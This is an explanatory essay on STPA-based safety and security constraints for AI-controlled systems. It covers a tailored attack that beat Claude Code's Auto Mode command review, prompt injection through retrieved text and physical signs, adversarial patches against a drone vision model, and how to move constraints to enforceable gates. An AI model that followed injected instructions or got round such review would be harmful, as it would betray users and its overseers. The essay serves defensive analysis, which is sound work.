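Attack success rates measured in testing can be a poor guide to how well a new attack will work, as a case from August shows. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, the model-based command review in Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Auto Mode, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

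The two results are compatible. If the 720 runs were independent, zero successes would put the failure rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like the 72 in the test, which did not include Rehberger's. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, also claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

The best current models have been tested against the constraint on retrieved text, and they violate it at low rates. An analyst who records such a rate should also record the model version, who wrote the attacks, whether the attackers could adapt and how many attempts they had. Without those details, 0.41% and 60% could both be recorded as the failure rate of similar products, with nothing to explain the difference.

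### A legal duty without a test

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes this kind of constraint a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which would include a printed patch.

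The duty does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley notes that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the date for high-risk AI built into products is 2 August 2028.

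Article 15 does not specify a failure rate, describe the attacker or set a number of attempts. One provider might run a fixed list of 72 attacks and another might pay specialists to attack the system for six months, and the article does not settle whether either is enough. One argument for the broad wording is that the article has to cover many kinds of systems and any number in it would soon be out of date. The Act leaves the details largely to technical standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators delayed the requirements partly so that companies would have those standards in time.

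However, the duty applies to the whole AI system, and Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A provider can therefore meet part of the duty with components other than the network.

### Moving the constraint to another component

To rewrite a constraint that is only an aspiration, the analyst identifies the command that would turn the network's mistake into a hazard and the condition that would make that command acceptable, regardless of why the network issued it. The analyst then assigns the new constraint to a component that can check that condition.

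| Before | After | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The detector shall not be fooled by a printed patch | The speed gate shall keep the car slow enough to stop within the distance that the laser scanner reports clear | An object that the scanner also misses |
| The agent shall ignore instructions in retrieved text | Once the agent has opened text from outside the company, the tool gate shall refuse every call that sends data or changes a record until the user starts a new session | A false summary shown to the user |
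| The support assistant shall not reveal other customers' records | The database service shall return only the records of the customer who has logged in | Disclosure of records the model saw in training |

The speed gate limits the car's speed according to the clear distance measured by a laser scanner, so it does not need to recognise pedestrians. A patterned shirt that confuses the image classifier does not stop the wearer's body from reflecting laser light, and the gate treats the wearer like any other obstacle. Suppose the scanner detects no obstacle within 40 m, the car brakes at 5 m/s² and the brakes respond after half a second. The highest permitted speed v satisfies 0.5v + v²/10 = 40, which gives 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. This calculation assumes that nobody steps into the gap from the side, so streets with pavements need a lower limit. An attacker can also make the car stop by putting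 an empty cardboard box in the road.

The tool gate applies a version of Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file. Hidden instructions may still influence the model, but the gate blocks the forwarding or payment they specify. The new session must not inherit the old conversation or any notes the agent made during it; otherwise the attacker's text would carry over. This constraint is too strict for an agent that answers customers' emails. Such an agent would need the labels and quarantined model of a system such as FIDES.

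Of the three constraints, the database constraint interferes least with the assistant's work, because the assistant rarely needs to read another customer's records. The assistant cannot disclose a record it never received, however the request is worded. The database service has to take the customer's identity from the login, because if the model supplied a customer number with each request, an attacker could use a prompt to make it supply a different one.

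The original sentences can stay in the file as training goals, much like the soft constraints on the wingman aircraft. The speed gate intervenes less often when the detector resists patches.

### When a low failure rate is enough

Some constraints have to be placed on the neural network itself. The eye-disease program that Hallajiyan and colleagues studied outputs a diagnosis, and the harm comes from someone believing a wrong one. A gate could block a wrong diagnosis only if it had the correct one to compare it with. The same is true of a summary that misleads its reader. For these outputs, developers can only lower the failure rate and measure it.

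Engineers who defend such measures point out that security rarely makes an attack impossible, and that a lock that takes an hour to pick is still useful. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors limited but useful, because they block unsophisticated attackers. An attacker needs 250 attempts on average to succeed against a model that follows hidden instructions 0.4% of the time, compared with about three against a model that follows them 36% of the time.

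Whether 250 attempts is a lot depends on what a failed attempt costs. If each is an email that nobody notices, the attacker can send 250 in a minute. Suppose instead that half of all failed attempts alert a person who then blocks the sender for good. The chance of one success before the first alert is

0.004 / (0.004 + 0.996 × 0.5) ≈ 0.8%

An attacker who can easily return under another name gets a fresh 0.8% each time, so the company also has to make new identities hard to obtain.

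A measured constraint can be enough when each successful attack does limited, repairable harm, the operator can see failed attempts, and the attacker has to practise on the live system. A support assistant that can refund at most $20 per verified customer may meet these conditions. The company can compare the expected loss with the cost of a stricter design, as shops do with theft.

The case is much weaker for the printed patch. An attacker can buy the same car or download a similar detector, try thousands of patterns at home without alerting the manufacturer, and use only the best one on the street. The tested failure rate then describes the attacker's trial patterns more than the one used in the attack. That pattern may also work on every car that runs the same network, and the harm to a pedestrian cannot be undone.

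## Checking the whole set of constraints

Engineers derive constraints one scenario at a time, so an analyst can grade every constraint correctly and still miss problems between them. Two constraints may depend on the same sensor, or one may forbid what another requires. Finding these problems requires comparing the constraints with each other.

One good example is a drone system from a wargame by Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. A swarm of drones patrols the perimeter of a military base under one human operator. The operator tells a language-model agent what to do, and the agent sends mission commands through a tool server to the flight controls. A vision model searches the sensor data for people, and the system alerts the operator when an unidentified person is present.

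### The coverage table

The analyst makes a table with a row for each scenario and a column for each constraint, and notes in each cell how the constraint affects the scenario. Two more rows give each constraint's grade and what it depends on. The scenarios below come from the wargame, but the constraints and grades are illustrative.

| Scenario | K-1: alert for every detected person without a friendly tag | K-2: vision model trained to resist patches | K-3: at most one drone off its route at a time | K-4: no waypoints outside the base |
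|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders wear friendly uniforms | Stops it, unless they have a tag | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Intruders wear patches that hide them from the vision model | No effect | May help | No effect | No effect |
| Decoys draw drones off their routes | No effect | No effect | Limits it | No effect |
| Text on a sign tells the agent to send the drones away | No effect | No effect | Limits it | Keeps the drones over the base |
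| *Grade* | Measured | Aspiration | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| *Depends on* | Vision model, tag list | Vision model | Satellite positions | Satellite positions |

The analyst first looks for rows that contain only aspirations. The patch row is one. Nobody has tested K-2, and K-1 does not help there because the program looks for a tag only after the vision model has detected a person.

To find constraints that fail together, the analyst takes each item in the bottom row, crosses out every constraint that depends on it, and checks which scenarios have no constraints left. K-3 and K-4 fail without reliable satellite positions. A drone could then report that it was on its route while it was somewhere else, or fly to a permitted waypoint and end up outside the base. K-1 and K-2 fail without the vision model. Each scenario in the table therefore has at least one component whose failure removes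 all its protection.

Motion sensors on the fence would help in all four rows, because they depend on neither the vision model nor the satellites. But their alerts would go to the same operator, and one attack in the wargame was to overwhelm the operator with alerts from the whole swarm. The operator therefore belongs in the bottom row as well.

Engineers have missed shared causes of failure in systems that had far more scrutiny. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives the example of the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, whose redundant units could fail from a common cause. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had disproved the assumption that the space shuttle's O-ring seals would fail independently, but nobody entered this result in the database at the NASA centre that made the launch decision.

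Every item in the bottom row also implies an assumption that somebody, who may work on another project, has to monitor. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes a trial in which a supplier wrote requirements for software that tracks drone deliveries. One requirement was that the drone detect false satellite signals, but the tracking software could not make it do so. Dstl warns that such requirements can get lost and recommends passing them to whoever is responsible for the other system.

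Real tables are much larger. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* states that STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for a complex system, such as helicopter operations, with little guidance on how to prioritise them. Software can search a table this large for rows that contain only aspirations and sort them by the severity of the loss.

Sorting by likelihood is less reliable. Leveson recommends asking only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. Engineers had assumed that the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries would have one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Estimates for attacks are even less reliable, since an untried attack may become common once somebody finds that it works.

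### The drone-swarm wargame

A coverage table contains only the scenarios that its writers thought of. In the wargame that Walsh and colleagues presented in March 2026, a second team looked for other scenarios. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. The attackers used a modified version of it because they had incomplete knowledge of the design.

The attackers chose which losses they wanted to cause, then worked out what any such drone system would have to do: plan a mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone stable and on course, and recognise and remember what to report. The defenders' design turned out to have all five functions. The attackers then looked for unsafe control actions and attacks that could cause them, preferring attacks that would work on many designs. They also listed the reconnaissance they would need.

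Both teams identified the same four losses but ranked them differently. The defenders put death and injury first and the loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers put the loss of sensitive information first. The hazards they identified mostly matched, although the defenders missed the possibility that a drone becomes uncontrollable.

Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks in detail, all meant to prevent an alert when an unidentified person is present:

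- **Disguise:** The system must not raise alerts for friendly troops, so the intruders dress like them. The defenders identified friendly troops by AprilTags, printed square codes that a camera can read, and the attack failed.
- **Patches:** The intruders wear patterns designed to hide them from the vision model. The defenders considered adversarial training and processing the images to weaken the patterns. The recorded outcome was that practical red teaming was required.
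- **Decoys:** A drone automatically leaves its route to investigate ambiguous signatures, so the attackers create some away from the real threat. The defenders had no countermeasure, and the attack succeeded.

The result for the disguise holds only if the intruders have no tag. An AprilTag contains an identification number but no secret, so anyone who photographs one can print a copy. To find out whether these defences stop the patch attack, which discussion could not settle, somebody has to print patches designed to defeat them and try those patches on the actual model.

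In the decoy attack, the drone investigates something ambiguous, as its designers intended, and leaves part of the perimeter unwatched, so nobody needs to fool a neural network. K-3 would limit the gap in coverage by keeping the other drones on their routes, but a second suspicious signature might then have to wait. The attackers had also considered triggering investigations by two drones at once.

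The attackers came up with 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the defenders' system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

Many of the attacks had little to do with AI. They included stringing wires less than a millimetre thick across the flight path, confusing the laser scanner with mirrors, draining the batteries and jamming the radio. Others targeted the agent by putting instructions in the physical environment or using false detections to corrupt its memory. A team that tested only the models would miss many of these attacks.

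The wargame covered one fictional deployment, and the teams argued the outcomes on paper. Walsh and colleagues are proponents of the method and did not compare it with another. The ten anticipated attacks show that STPA-Sec can help defenders, but not that it works better than an ordinary list of known attacks. The wargame is stronger evidence of the method's limits, since defenders who used it carefully still missed about half the attacks. Defenders may miss a larger share against other attackers, because both teams in the wargame worked from the same theory and were likely to notice similar things.

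Each unanticipated attack should become a new row in the coverage table. Failed attacks should be included because a later design change may remove whatever stopped them.

### An audit of a large STPA project

Gaps in a coverage table may also mean that the team skipped parts of the analysis. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), known as J3307, sets out what an STPA must include. Practitioners from more than 47 companies wrote the standard over five years (Vernacchia, *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*, 2025). It requires teams to document the results of every sub-step, and it also covers planning and the work that follows the analysis.

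Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, used J3307 to audit a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to a high-consequence information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project was not producing the expected results, and its sponsor had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The auditors reviewed the team's documents, from hazards to constraints, and interviewed the programme office, the team and neighbouring teams. They scored 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed).

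Of the 70 items, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3. The other two did not apply. The team had used STPA's vocabulary without performing most of the required activities, and several of the activities it had completed lacked the expected evidence. Thomas and Young attribute this mainly to the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training, and a plan for reviews, participation and quality checks. They contrast the team with one from the US Air Force that followed their recommended steps in one to two weeks, before flight tests of an AI-flown aircraft.

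The auditors acknowledge that the scores are partly unfair to the team, because SAE published the standard only in March 2025. Thomas co-developed STPA and Young created STPA-Sec, so both have an interest in blaming poor execution instead of the method. One failed project and one successful project cannot show which is at fault. The audit shows that a team can produce hazards, scenarios and constraints while skipping most of the work behind them. A good score would show only that a team had done this work, and the constraints themselves would still need checking.

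### Safety and security constraints that conflict

Safety constraints often require an action that security constraints forbid. In *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*, Pereira, Hirata and colleagues examine the kind of revolving door with a metal detector used in banks. Their safety analysis requires the guard to unlock the door in an emergency so that people can escape a fire, but their security analysis requires the door never to unlock in an emergency, in case an armed person tries to enter.

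To find such conflicts automatically, Pereira and colleagues write each constraint in four parts: who acts, whether the action is required or forbidden, what the action is, and in what context. Software then compares each safety constraint with each security constraint. With 12 safety and 10 security constraints, there are 120 pairs.

Constraints can also conflict when their contexts are worded differently. One safety constraint requires the door to unlock in an emergency, and another forbids unlocking it while an armed person is in the entrance lane. Both apply if a fire starts while an armed person is there. The software therefore has to test whether two contexts can occur together, as well as whether they match.

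Pereira and colleagues resolve their conflict by having the guard unlock the exit in an emergency but leave the entrance locked. This also resolves the case of the armed person in the entrance lane.

A lockout is a particularly dangerous kind of conflict because it can exclude the person who could prevent the loss. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight, alone in the cockpit, deliberately set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. The door worked as designed, but it protected the cockpit only against threats from outside. *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, the report by the French investigation agency BEA, found that security requirements for intruder-resistant doors had made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the aircraft crashed, killing all 150 people on board.

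The drone system could have a similar fault. If the drones accept commands only from the agent, an outsider cannot steer them, but the operator cannot steer them either, even when hidden instructions have misled the agent.

Stakeholders can settle a conflict by going back to the losses:

1. Describe a situation in which both constraints apply.
2. Write down which loss could follow from obeying each constraint, and how soon it would become irreversible.
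3. Look for a change in the design or the wording that prevents both losses.
4. If there is none, have the stakeholders decide which loss is less acceptable and write a narrow exception to the other constraint.
5. Analyse the exception as a new command, because an attacker may try to trigger it.

Suppose a driverless car blocks a fire engine. A safety constraint requires the car to move when a firefighter asks, but a security constraint forbids it to obey strangers. People could die within minutes if the car refuses, but a thief could take it if it obeys. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires manufacturers to give first responders access to manual override systems and to answer their calls within 30 seconds. Under the state law published by FindLaw, a remote operator must also be able to immobilise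 the car, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs.

An impostor could use the same override. A manufacturer could limit the damage by capping the car at walking pace while the override is active and alerting the remote operator. A thief could still take the car at that speed, but the stakeholders would probably accept that risk to let a fire engine through.

Responses to an attack need the same check. Dstl points out that when an attack shuts down or degrades a railway service, signallers and drivers may lose information they need for safety. A defender who disconnects the service to contain the attack could cause the same loss of information.

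### Monitoring the assumptions

Constraints can stop working after deployment even if nobody changes them. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, somebody turned off the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool, and staff raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. The chemical escaped in 1984, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. As Leveson recounts, an audit two years earlier had found many of the plant's faults, but the company did not make sure anyone corrected them.

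Leveson recommends recording how and when to check each vulnerable assumption, what to do if it fails, and who is responsible. The response should be agreed in advance, because people under pressure tend to explain warnings away. For the drone system, the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Signal that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only friendly troops have tags | Head of base security | The same tag appears in two places at once | Cancel the tag and question both wearers |
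| Satellite positions are accurate to within 10 m | Flight-safety engineer | The base radar disagrees by more than 10 m | Land the drone under radar guidance |
| The operator reads the alerts | Shift supervisor | A test alert goes unanswered for a minute | Call in a second operator |
| The vision model is the tested version | Release manager | The file's hash does not match | Reload the approved version |

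Collecting more data does not make up for choosing the wrong signals. NASA was gathering 600 measurements a month on the space shuttle programme just before the Columbia accident, and none helped predict it. In a trial at a drinking-water plant, researchers used an extension of STPA to identify 43 warning signs, 37 of which the staff had not been using. The plant added 14 of the 43 to its safety system.

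Leveson also uses *signposts*, changes that designers identify in advance as reasons to repeat part of the analysis. Three matter most for a learned controller:

- **The model changes.** Engineers repeat the tests behind every measured constraint and any proofs about the network. K-3 and K-4 are enforceable and still hold, but the engineers should check whether the gate now intervenes more often.
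- **The agent gets a new tool.** The analyst adds a command to the control structure, looks for ways it could be unsafe, and checks that the existing gates cover it.
- **The system gets a new data source.** The analyst adds an input, finds out who could write to it, and checks whether it shares a sensor or network link with existing sources.

The model can also change without the operator noticing, especially if another company hosts it. When Tetteh and colleagues analysed their own safety tool, one hazard they found was that it could silently attribute two results to different model versions. An operator can log the model version with every command and have a program stop the agent if that version is not on the approved list. This works only if the host reports changes accurately, so the operator should also run a fixed set of test cases regularly and investigate any unexpected difference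 in the results.

Assumptions about other organisations also need owners. *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* (2026) applies this idea to UK roads. It lists the organisations and people who influence safety, the assumptions about them that could contribute to deaths, and ways to monitor those assumptions over the system's lifetime.

### Recording the remaining risk

Some scenarios will still be addressed only by an aspiration when the system is ready for use. The stakeholders then have to decide whether to accept the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all the other constraints are in place.

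The specification of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, is a good model for recording such risks. Leveson quotes its list of limitations, which includes that TCAS provides no protection against aircraft without working transponders, the devices that report an aircraft's position to others. That limitation leads to the assumption that aircraft without transponders stay out of the airspace, which somebody can check.

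For the patch attack on the drone system, an entry might read as follows. The details are illustrative.

| | Residual risk R-1 |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An intruder wearing a printed patch crosses the perimeter, and the vision model does not detect a person |
| Possible losses | Death or injury; failure to defend the base |
| Constraint | The vision model shall detect people who wear patches |
| Grade | Aspiration: the developers trained the model on patches, but nobody has tested it with printed ones |
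| What the attacker needs | A printer and a similar model to practise on |
| Other protection | Fence sensors on the north and east sides, none on the south and west |
| Temporary measure | Guards patrol the south and west sides every 30 minutes |
| Next step | A red team tests 50 patches designed against this model by 28 February 2027 |
| Accepted by | The base commander, until 31 March 2027 or the next change of model, whichever comes first |

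An entry that read "patch risk mitigated by adversarial training" would hide that nobody knows whether the training works. The person who accepts the risk should have the authority to keep the system out of service, which the model's developers may not have. When the acceptance expires, somebody has to make the decision again.

The test in February may not reduce the risk. If 20 of the 50 patches defeat the model, the constraint's status changes from aspiration to measured, with a failure rate of 40% against those patches. The commander would then have better evidence and a good reason to install fence sensors on the other two sides before relying on the drones.
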